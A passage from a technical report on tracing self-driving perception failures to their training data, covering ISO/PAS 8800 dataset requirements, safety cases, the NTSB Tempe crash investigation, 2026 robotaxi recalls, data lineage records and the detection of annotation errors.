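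Testing may not expose this, because the verification team in the example also uses artificially altered images when it cannot obtain real ones. If both teams use the same generator, a good result in heavy rain shows that the detector can handle the generator's output. Even a small set of real heavy-rain images, kept out of training, would be better evidence. The developers' records should distinguish real from synthetic samples. Otherwise an investigator may see that the dataset meets DR5 and wrongly rule out a shortage of real rain images.

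Fog raises a similar issue. The verification team simulated fog with artificial haze and used DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, to find that the selected model kept its AP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. To know whether this satisfies MLR2, engineers must establish which haze level corresponds to "high" fog. If that level is above 0.5, one option Hawkins mentions is to let the system operate only up to a certain level of fog.

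### Duties and properties in ISO/PAS 8800

The limit on haze illustrates a duty in ISO/PAS 8800: if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its inputs, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. The duties that Hawkins lists for datasets are that developers must:

- define a dataset lifecycle, from gathering data to maintenance, that allows them to revise the dataset when requirements change or when insufficiencies appear after deployment;
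- identify the dataset's safety-related properties and use them throughout this lifecycle;
- analyse the dataset for possible insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate AI safety requirements;
- write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies and specify ways to prevent or mitigate them;
- ensure traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements.

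"Root causes" here means the causes of a flaw in the dataset. If the dataset has too little data recorded in rain, the root cause might be that the company recorded only in summer. Identifying that cause helps prevent another shortage, but does not show that the shortage made the detector miss a sign. Similarly, the duty to identify an insufficiency's "potential" to violate a safety requirement does not require proof that it has done so.

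Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness means that the data covers the defined inputs, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances, and that its metadata is filled in. Independence rules out the kind of overlap between training and test data described earlier. The stop-sign example instead uses relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and none of DR1 to DR5 requires independence.

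A dataset requirement can be easy to check and still be inadequate. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated would fail, which is a useful check on the process because it shows engineers that 1,500 images bypassed annotation. Another requirement limits the occlusion of annotated pedestrians to 70 percent. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass, but it would be poor training data for detecting a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

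### Searching for dataset insufficiencies

Developers can write requirements only for insufficiencies they have thought of. Abbaspour and colleagues describe four established safety analysis methods that can help developers find more. The stop-sign dataset shows how each method would work.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For example, applying "less" to weather might lead them to ask what would happen if the dataset had fewer heavy-rain images than planned. This is a good way to prompt ideas early on, but it relies on the experts' judgement, takes a lot of work, and does not measure how much worse the detector would perform.

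Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts with an unwanted event and works down to combinations of causes. Under "detector misses stop sign", a team might draw branches for a lack of heavy-rain images and for incorrect bounding boxes. The method can miss any hazard that nobody has chosen as a starting event. Its basic AND/OR logic is also poorly suited to causes with gradual effects, such as when each hundred additional rain images makes misses slightly less common.

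FMEA, a forward analysis, might start with an annotator who draws a box around only the visible half of a sign, which teaches the detector to return boxes that are too small. The team can then rank this failure against others. Because FMEA covers failures one at a time, it may miss an interaction, such as a labelling mistake that does little harm in a large set of images but a great deal in a small one.

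System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how people and systems control a process and when their actions could be unsafe. For example, a manager might approve retraining on last year's dataset after the company has expanded to a rainier region. This could be unsafe even if every label is correct and every annotator followed instructions. STPA can find such organisational causes, but it produces many scenarios and offers little help in deciding which matter most.

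The methods complement one another, and using several will probably identify more suspected defects, but none can establish how a defect affected a particular network.

### Where the links stop in three safety cases

AMLAS, the University of York method that SMIRK follows, covers the whole chain from system safety requirements to data. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. Developers have to show only that the data makes such a model possible, typically through expert review and statistical analysis. In one AMLAS example, a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, which might prompt its developers to collect more of them. This is reasonable, but the higher failure rate does not prove that a shortage of such images caused the failures. Glare may have left too little of the object visible, in which case more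 training images may not help much.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, concentrate on the connection between crashes and perception errors. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), divides the risk of a crash into three factors for each hazardous situation:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(harmful sequence of errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors)

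Their worked example is a vehicle approaching a stopped car, with a laser-based detector that processes ten frames a second. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and a braking interruption of about five more frames can then cause a collision. At least 14 misses are therefore necessary for a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if p is the probability of a miss in each frame and misses are independent, the probability of a harmful sequence is at most:

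Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues estimated p separately for ordinary and crowded scenes. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error gave upper limits of 6.7 and 11.0 percent. Crowded scenes are much rarer and had a lower measured miss rate, but they account for about 89 percent of the resulting limit on harmful sequences because their sample was so small. The formula gives a probability of about one in ten million at the measured 4.5 percent, but about one in 500 at 11.0 percent. Collecting more crowded test frames could therefore lower the calculated risk substantially without any change to the detector.

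The final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which at ten frames a second would permit one crash in about 126 hours of driving. This is a cautious upper limit, not a forecast, and it covers only one hazard. But it assumes that misses are independent, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is not valid for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in a thousand is missed in this way, harmful sequences will occur in at least 0.1 percent of approaches, ten times the calculated limit for such sequences.

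ISCaP makes the upper part of the chain much more precise than the stop-sign example does. It counts only errors that could contribute to a particular hazard, whereas AP counts every error. The chain in ISCaP ends at the detector's error rate on test data, and a separate argument must establish that the data is adequate. An investigator can use ISCaP to work out which crash risks a higher miss rate affects, but not which training images may have caused it.

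A later York case study stops at the same point. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with the requirement that a vehicle stay within its safe driving area on a motorway, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this it derives a requirement that the error in the vehicle's estimated position within its lane must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. It then derives requirements for the lane-detection model, including recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995, and justifies each link in writing.

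These justifications show where the argument relies on judgement rather than calculation. For errors that tend to persist from frame to frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973. After considering other safeguards and test results, they choose a practical minimum of 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They also recognise that a dataset gap can cause a failure that is certain to recur until someone fixes it, and that a probability limit does not address such a failure. They leave deriving dataset requirements to future work.

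SMIRK's safety case extends to the data. Borg and colleagues publish a matrix whose rows list the model's safety, performance and robustness requirements and whose columns list dataset requirements. A cross means that the dataset requirement at least partly addresses the model requirement. It does not show how large the effect is or whether anyone has measured it.

### Using the links to investigate a failure

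If the system misses a stop sign half hidden in heavy rain, an investigator can use the chain to decide where to start. DR5 leads to the number of real heavy-rain images and the quality of the synthetic ones, and DR3 leads to the boxes around partly hidden signs. In the other direction, the links identify claims that may no longer hold: that the dataset meets DR3 and DR5, that the model meets MLR2, and that the component meets SR1. The chain doesn't include the truck's training data, so the investigator would have to add it to the list of possible causes.

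SMIRK's published results allow a more realistic trial. On the verification images, the pedestrian detector alone missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres. When Borg and colleagues added the anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, the number rose to 2,927. The overall miss rate was still 3.2 percent, well within the 7 percent limit, but most of the additional misses involved one figure, the construction worker. Across all distances, misses of this figure rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of the adult woman rose only from 74 to 87.

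The matrix links the miss-rate requirement to only one dataset requirement, which is to include all types of pedestrian in the ODD. Since the team had reserved the construction worker for verification, the matrix leads directly to a plausible cause, his absence from the training set. An overly strict rejection threshold is another possible cause, but the dataset requirements do not cover it. Retraining the anomaly detector with the construction worker included and the threshold unchanged would show how much his absence contributed.

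The matrix is less helpful for the requirement on consecutive frames. With the anomaly detector, 2.3 percent of five-frame sequences contained more than one miss, compared with 0.13 percent without it. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3 percent, but the requirement as written allows only 1 percent. They mark this requirement in the matrix as unrelated to the data requirements, so the matrix would not lead an engineer from the repeated misses to the missing construction worker.

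## From a road incident to a perception error and a training record

The SMIRK team could count every missed pedestrian because the simulator supplied the true positions. After an incident on a real road, nobody has such a list. Investigators must first establish whether there was a perception error at all, and only then can they ask which data to examine. They can do this in five steps:

1. Preserve the vehicle's logs, including the raw sensor data and the exact software version.
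2. Reconstruct what was really on the road.
3. Replay the recorded input through the software version that was driving.
4. Find the first wrong output.
5. Test whether correcting that output would have changed what the vehicle did.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did much of this tracing when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The modified Volvo had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

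### Logs, reality and replay

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the software version (2018.071.3p1) and the date of the last sensor calibration, five days before the crash. Uber gave investigators data covering the vehicle's roughly 39 minutes on public roads. Volvo's control modules had stored some of the same measurements of the vehicle's motion, and the NTSB verified that the two sources agreed. This check was useful because Uber supplied most of the other evidence about the automated system, but it couldn't cover the perception outputs, which only Uber's system had recorded.

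Investigators needed more than the video to reconstruct the scene. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the footage. Radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) had registered her more than five seconds before impact.

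Uber played back the recorded sensor and vehicle data for the investigators, who built a timeline from it. A playback shows only what the vehicle logged, so engineers have to rerun the software on the raw input to see other values, such as a box that scored just below the threshold. They should first check that the rerun reproduces the logged outputs. If it doesn't, timing or hardware may differ, and conclusions from the rerun are unreliable. The rerun should use the software version that the vehicle was running, because a newer one may no longer make the error.

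### The first wrong output in Tempe

The NTSB's timeline contains these changes in how the system classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
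| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its first error was classifying her as a vehicle, not failing to detect her.

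The misclassifications did so much harm because of how Uber had designed path prediction. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary, and it generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms.

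The NTSB's explanation of the misclassification is less clear. It first attributes the system's failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalking. Elsewhere, it states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it describes object identification as challenging for any automated driving system. The assumption about crosswalks explains well why the system predicted the wrong path, but it doesn't obviously explain why the software classified a person as a vehicle.

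An engineer might suspect that the training data included too few people pushing bicycles at night. Neither the *Vehicle Automation Report* nor the findings of the final report mention training data, so they neither support this suspicion nor rule it out. Testing it would require the classifier's training records and other images of people with bicycles.

### Would a correct output have changed the outcome?

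After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. The company told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the newer software would have avoided the crash. But Uber had also changed path prediction, emergency braking and other parts of the system, so the test cannot isolate the effect of classification. To isolate it, engineers would have to rerun the old software and change only the woman's class, to "pedestrian" from the first detection onwards. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes no such test.

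Volvo tested a different correction by simulating the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. Uber had disabled this braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radars might interfere with Volvo's. The simulations covered 20 variations of the woman's movement and assumed ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The crash may therefore have been avoidable without any change to Uber's perception outputs. More than one correction can pass the test in step 5, so passing it does not show that the fault corrected was the only cause.

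Replaying recordings also has a technical limit. Once the corrected software brakes, the vehicle would no longer be where it was in the recording, and its cameras would capture different images. Engineers then need a simulator that can generate new sensor data.

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) automates the last two steps in such a simulator. The driving system it tests, Pylot, has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *MoDitector* compares perception's output with the simulator's true object positions, but judges each later module on the input that module received. For example, if perception places a car one metre too far left, *MoDitector* shifts the car's true path one metre left before comparing it with the predicted path, so that prediction isn't blamed for perception's mistake.

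They attributed a collision to a module only if that module alone exceeded a set error tolerance in the final half-second. They then reran the collisions with that module's output corrected. Correct object positions prevented 89.2 percent of the collisions attributed to perception. In most of the others, the later modules probably still produced an unsafe decision. For planning and control, the "correct" output was immediate braking, which prevented every collision. This is weaker evidence for the attribution, because braking might have prevented many of these collisions whatever their cause.

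The half-second window would have started too late in Tempe. By then the system had already determined that the woman was in its path, and the changes in classification that had delayed this were over. A window has to start while the vehicle can still avoid the crash.

Wang and colleagues also ran two older test generators on Pylot, which produced 363 collisions. In 237 of these, or 65 percent, they could not single out one faulty module, typically because several had made errors before the crash. Many perception errors also do no harm, so finding one in the log does not by itself explain a crash. When they randomly distorted the detected boxes by up to 20 percent in runs that had previously gone well, about 6 percent of the runs failed. With distortions of up to 50 percent, 19 percent failed.

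*ROCAS* (2024) replays an accident in a simulator from recorded positions, then varies both the physical surroundings and the software's settings to identify the object that triggered the accident and the setting that allowed it. If the problem lies in what a network learned, investigators still have to trace it to the training data.

### Two recalls in 2026

Public information about more recent incidents usually stops much earlier. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States files a defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. The form has a field for describing the cause, which the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox both left blank in the summer of 2026.

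Waymo's recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless travel on freeways. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the defect to its vehicles wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

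A wrong priority is a planning failure. A failure to recognise the zone could be a perception error, but a vehicle could also detect every cone and still not infer that the lane is closed. Waymo comes closest to identifying a wrong perception output when it says that the vehicles in the Phoenix events "did not recognize" the closure signs. It does not explain whether the detector missed the sign, assigned it the wrong class, or detected it correctly but a later stage did not use the result.

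In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. In the amended version of 2 July, it says that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned construction zones. These measures address both suspected failures, so we cannot tell from them which one occurred in which event. Better recognition could come from new training images, a new rule or different use of maps, and Waymo does not specify which.

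Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026) covers 105 vehicles and a single event. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. No one was injured. Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which again covers more than one stage.

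According to Zoox, its vehicles could already detect smoke, and the update improves that ability. The company investigated the root cause for more than two weeks and discussed it with NHTSA, and may well know more than it published. Smoke can also limit what sensors receive, and the report does not distinguish that possibility from a weakness in the software.

In their filings, Waymo and Zoox each identify a triggering condition and an unsafe action. Between the two, Waymo describes two possible failures, and Zoox describes a general failure to detect and respond. Neither company identifies a data defect, and the filings give no basis for inferring one.

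### The lineage record

Suppose a company's own engineers establish that its detector returned no box for a clearly visible stop sign. They then need data lineage to find out what that version of the detector was trained on. Data lineage is a record of where each image and label came from, how it changed and which model versions used it.

An international standard covers part of this work. Part 4 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), also known as ISO/IEC 5259-4, treats labelling as a process, with separate clauses on specifications, participants' roles, tools, the assignment of tasks, quality checks and revision. It applies to organisations of every type and does not define particular tools. A driving company therefore has to work out its own record, including details specific to vehicles, such as sensor calibration. For each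 training image, the record could have these fields:

| Field | What it contains | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Vehicle, camera, place, time and conditions | Do the images of half-hidden signs all come from one street or one rainy day? |
| Sensor calibration | Calibration values in force during the drive | Is a box in the wrong place because of the annotator or a misaligned sensor? |
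| Annotation batch | Batch number, date, supplier and review results | Which other labels went through the same process as the wrong one? |
| Guideline version | The labelling instructions in force | Did the annotator break the rule, or was the rule wrong? |
| Annotator or labelling tool | A coded identity, or the tool's version and settings | Do the errors follow one person or one tool? |
| Augmentation | Changes made to the image for training, with random seeds | What did the network actually receive? |
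| Dataset split | Training, validation or test set, with its version | Could this image have influenced the detector's parameters? |
| Training run | Dataset version, code, settings, starting network and resulting model | Which deployed models learned from this label, and can anyone repeat the training? |

The guideline version determines how widely engineers need to search. For example, they might find a box around only the visible half of a stop sign. If the guidelines at the time told annotators to mark the visible part, everyone who followed them will have drawn similar boxes, and the engineers must search every batch labelled under that version. If the guidelines required the whole sign, as DR3 does, this annotator made a mistake, and the engineers can start with the same person's other work. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), based on 19 interviews about annotation for automated driving,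 recommends linking labels to guideline versions and tool configurations. One practitioner said, "We couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue."

Augmentation is easy to overlook because it often happens during training and leaves no new file. A program might crop each image at random to add variety. If a crop removes a stop sign but a bug keeps the sign's label, the network learns from a wrong example even though the stored image and label are both correct. Engineers can recreate the faulty example only if they know the program version, its settings and the random seed.

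The record also has to preserve old labels. If a company corrects a box and overwrites the original, an investigator will see a correct label that the failed detector never learned from. One solution is to keep labels in a separate document from the recording, which ISO/IEC 5259-4 calls stand-off annotation. The company can then store several versions of the labels for the same unchanged image.

Common software can handle much of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes DVC and MLflow as a frequent combination of open tools. DVC stores versions of datasets, and MLflow logs the settings and results of each training run. DVC identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a dataset version refers to the exact bytes of every image. The W3C's PROV model is a shared vocabulary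 for connecting such records. A developer could use it to record, for example, that an annotation task used image 4711 and generated a label attributed to annotator 17.

Information about the labelling needs the same treatment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites LIFEDATA, a system that stores versions of annotation activities and annotator information together with the dataset. The review also covers methods that combine the hashes of data, code and model into one hash and store it in a ledger that is hard to alter. This makes undocumented changes easier to detect, but it does not protect against an annotator's mistake, because an incorrect label also has a valid hash.

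Lineage also has no entry for an image that nobody collected. If a collection gap caused a miss, engineers can trace the miss only to a count of relevant images, such as three images of half-hidden stop signs in real heavy rain, rather than to a particular record. They can make that count only if someone recorded the weather and how much of each sign was visible.

### Where the trail weakens

Even careful records become harder to use when a machine produces the labels. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a pipeline in which rules and trained models label recorded driving scenes at scale. For complex or ambiguous relationships in a scene, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposes labels and people review them. A single label can depend on a rule, two models and a reviewer. Engineers could not tell from an entry marked "automatic" which of them made a mistake. To find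 out why a labelling model was wrong, they would also need the lineage of that model's own training data.

Machine labelling does have one advantage for an investigator. If the company kept the labelling model, engineers can run the same version on other images and look for the same mistake, whereas a human annotator may have left by the time of the investigation.

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, many of them in the car industry. One engineer's team trains a model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually high loss as a sign that the annotation is wrong. The team then reworks the sequences with high loss before the next round of training. This can find far more errors than manual review, but it is circular, because the model learned from annotations of the same kind.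 If the annotations consistently omit half-hidden signs, the model may learn to omit them too, and the loss will stay low. Each round of corrections also changes the dataset, so the lineage record must show which labels each round used.

Many developers start from a network that another organisation has trained, as the team in Hawkins's stop-sign example did with its truck network. The training records may exist but belong to that organisation. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why a supplier may not disclose its training data: licences may forbid it, training methods may be trade secrets, and disclosure may increase the supplier's liability. Documents that describe individual models or datasets don't solve this problem, because they don't connect each model to everything it depends on.

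The paper proposes that suppliers exchange signed, software-verifiable claims about what went into a model. For instance, a supplier might certify, without handing over the images, that it trained a network only on data from right-hand-drive countries. This would help with questions that someone anticipated, but after an incident investigators often need to ask something new, such as how many of the images showed stop signs behind branches. Without access to the data, they would depend on the supplier to find out.

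Ordinary supplier relationships can also make a failure hard to trace. A car maker may buy its detector from a company that pays another company to label the images. If the labelling company deletes its task logs, the car maker may have only a batch number and be unable to identify the annotator or tool. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that inconsistencies often arise at handovers between the client, the quality checkers and the annotators, and that poor logging makes labelling decisions untraceable. The same can happen within one company. According to Gopinath and colleagues, teams own individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody owns the chain connecting them. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct.

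### Driving models without a perception output

End-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands, make the investigation harder. If such a vehicle runs a stop sign, replay will reproduce the wrong path, but there may be no intermediate output to inspect. Engineers can't tell from the path alone whether the model failed to detect the sign or detected it but didn't plan a stop. They also have no bounding box to replace with a correct one, so they can't carry out the fifth step in the usual way.

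One practitioner whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed called this a "pixel to torque" problem, meaning that when the vehicle acts wrongly, it is hard to know whether the pixels, the training data or the model's internals are responsible. Another said they had to rely on experiments and comparisons between model versions. For example, engineers can digitally remove a branch from in front of the sign and see whether the planned path changes. If it does, the branch was probably part of the triggering condition, but the engineers would still not know why the model could not cope with it.

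Adding an output that lists detected objects would only partly help. A correct stop-sign box would show that the model had extracted enough information to find the sign, but not that the planned path depended on that information.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, try to identify what a planned path depends on. Their method searches the images from six cameras for regions that are enough to reproduce the path when the rest is hidden, and that change the path when they are hidden themselves. They applied it to three end-to-end planners on the nuScenes dataset. The distribution of these regions helped predict which planned paths would hit an obstacle, with a score of 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A map of the regions could show an investigator that the planner relied on a parked van and not on the stop sign, but it would not identify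 the training examples that taught the planner to do so.

*CorrectAD* (2025) uses a model to attribute a collision directly to the foreground, the background or the weather. The model takes the six camera views and the planned path as input, and gives a confidence score with its answer. These answers are a reasonable way to sort a large number of failures, but each remains a hypothesis until someone changes the suspected condition and runs the planner again.

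End-to-end training also changes what counts as a wrong label. When a planner learns by imitating human drivers, the label for a scene is the path the driver took, and there may be no annotator or bounding box. A driver who rolled through a stop sign has supplied a bad example, even if every sensor recorded it accurately. Gopinath and colleagues report that teams therefore have to judge whether recorded driving is behaviour the model should learn. For these models, the lineage record needs to include who or what made that judgement and the rules applied.

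## Annotation errors and how they are found

With a good lineage record, engineers can list every label a failed detector learned from, but they then have to find the wrong ones. For the stop-sign detector, this could mean searching 52,000 images for bad boxes around half-hidden signs and for signs with no box.

### Eighteen kinds of annotation problem

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* is based on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. Saeeda and colleagues dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer and sorted the remaining 18 types into three categories.

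| Heading | Types | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, missing feedback loop, privacy omissions, missing edge cases, selection bias, unsynchronised sensors | Annotators did not know whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, bad bounding box, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, bias-driven errors | A list of classes drawn up in the US had no entry for trams |
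| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, ignorance of the purpose, poor hand-offs, limited review and logging, lack of standards, misaligned sensor labels | A client's labelling guidelines ran to 140 pages |

Only some of these are flaws in the labels themselves. A missing feedback loop is a fault in the process, where annotators repeat their mistakes because nobody points them out. Selection bias and missing edge cases are largely gaps in data collection, which relabelling cannot fill. The headings also overlap, since "insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" are hard to tell apart. The process faults still help an investigator estimate how far a mistake has spread. For example, if the class list has no trams, every tram in the dataset has the wrong label or none.

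Four practitioners, one from a car maker and three from suppliers, then reviewed the list. The car maker's safety expert called it a "failure-mode catalogue" and thought it could help diagnose missed detections. But the list is based on experts' opinions, and how often experts mention a problem is a poor guide to how often it occurs. Saeeda and colleagues also did not measure how any of the 18 error types affects a detector. One reviewer asked for severity and probability ratings, which the list does not yet include.

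### Random and systematic errors

The reviewers considered systematic mislabelling among the most damaging problems. One interviewee had seen annotators consistently mislabel certain subsets, such as red cars. Another described annotators approving whatever labels an automatic tool proposed. Random errors, by contrast, are unrelated to what the image shows.

A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Take a group of training images that look much alike to the network, and suppose annotators have marked the stop sign in a fraction q of them. If the network gives all of these signs the same score s, its average classification loss is

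−q · ln s − (1 − q) · ln(1 − s)

This is smallest when s = q, so training pushes the score towards the fraction of signs that have labels.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 stop signs and annotators overlook 50 of them. If the 50 are a random selection, the fraction of signs labeled, q, is 0.95 everywhere, and the detector still finds stop signs with high confidence. If all 50 instead belong to a group of 60 half-hidden signs in heavy rain, q for that group is 10/60, or 0.17, and a typical confidence threshold would discard the detector's boxes for those signs. The overall error rate is 5 percent in both cases. A real detector's confidence follows q only roughly, because real detectors use more complicated losses and also learn from images outside the group.

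### Measured effects on detectors

In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023), Schubert, Kahl and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20 percent of the labels in two training sets. They deleted 5 percent of the boxes, gave 5 percent the wrong class, shifted or resized 5 percent, and moved 5 percent to other images, where the boxes marked no object. On BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes, average precision fell from 52.1 to 50.3 percent for one detector and from 56.8 to 52.9 percent for a larger one. On photographs with letters pasted into them, it fell by 0.2 and 1.2 points respectively.

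These losses are small for so many wrong labels, and they fit the calculation above because the errors were random. The experiment can't show which type of error did the most harm, since all four were present at once. Schubert and colleagues cite experiments by others in which detectors tolerated some missing boxes well, but boxes of the wrong size significantly worsened the detection of dental calculus on X-rays. Average precision over all objects could also hide a large loss on a small group, such as half-hidden signs.

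Real errors are less evenly spread. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had four well-known datasets annotated again, including two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. The new annotators tried to mark every visible object, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The table compares the old and new labels, as a percentage of the original number of boxes. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 80 percent after the answers are combined.

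| Dataset and objects counted | Missing box | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in all four datasets, which is true when small and doubtful objects are counted. Among clear objects, badly placed boxes were more common than missing ones in three of the four, including KITTI. The KITTI figure of 57.4 percent should also be read with caution, because many of the "missing" boxes are for objects that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled in regions they marked "don't care".

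The team also trained three detectors on the old labels and again on the new ones. On Cityscapes, training on the new labels raised scores by only 0.4 to 1.5 points against the new test labels and changed them by between −0.5 and +0.7 points against the old. On KITTI, it raised scores by 28 to 34 points against the new test labels and lowered them by 36 to 44 points against the old. The detectors had evidently learned each dataset's labelling conventions, including which objects to leave out. Systematic differences in labelling can be expected to have this kind of effect, though much of the difference here is probably due to policy rather than mistakes.

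### When annotators disagree

Some objects have no label that everyone would accept. Penquitt and colleagues therefore record a soft label, a probability for each class based on the annotators' answers. A distant vehicle might be labeled 60 percent van and 40 percent car.

The validation images of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, originally had 75 labelled stop signs. The new annotation, which kept only boxes whose most likely class had a probability above one half, has 52. Penquitt and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to inconsistent criteria and ambiguity. The new annotators may also have overlooked a few signs.

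Agreement can also be misleading, because people tend to accept a suggested answer. For kitchen objects in COCO, annotators who saw a suggested class chose it 90 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for annotators who saw no suggestion. Annotators showed no such bias on KITTI. Asking without a suggestion took about twice as long. A company whose annotators review machine-made labels should therefore have them label some objects without seeing the machine's answer, to check how often they choose it on their own.

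Annotators can usually tell whether a distant object was a stop sign by checking later frames, taken when the vehicle was closer. The labelling rule must still specify whether they should mark it in the early frames, where they could only guess from a single image.

### Comparing labels with a detector

Annotating everything again is expensive. Re-annotation for the 2026 benchmark took 5,000 paid hours, and the new labels still missed an estimated 4 percent of visible objects in Cityscapes and 12 percent in KITTI. Most methods for finding annotation errors therefore use a trained model to choose which labels people should check.

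The simplest method is to run a detector over the labelled images and look for boxes that match no annotation of the same class. Each is either an object the annotators missed or a false alarm, and a person decides which. Reviewers start with the boxes that have the highest confidence scores. MetaDetect refines this order by using a second model to estimate which of the detector's boxes are correct, and ObjectLab does so by scoring the quality of each image's labels.

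Schubert and colleagues instead use the training loss of each object. Their method needs a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then refines and classifies them. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on an image and add the annotated boxes to its proposals, so that every existing label gets a check.
2. Calculate the loss of each box at both stages against the existing labels, as in training.
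3. Add the two losses together and sort the boxes from highest to lowest.
4. Have a person review the boxes at the top of the list.

An unlabelled stop sign produces a high loss in the first stage because the detector confidently predicts an object where the labels indicate background. A labelled box with no object in it produces a conflict there too, because the detector predicts background where the labels indicate an object. A wrong class label raises the classification loss in the second stage, and a shifted box raises the position losses.

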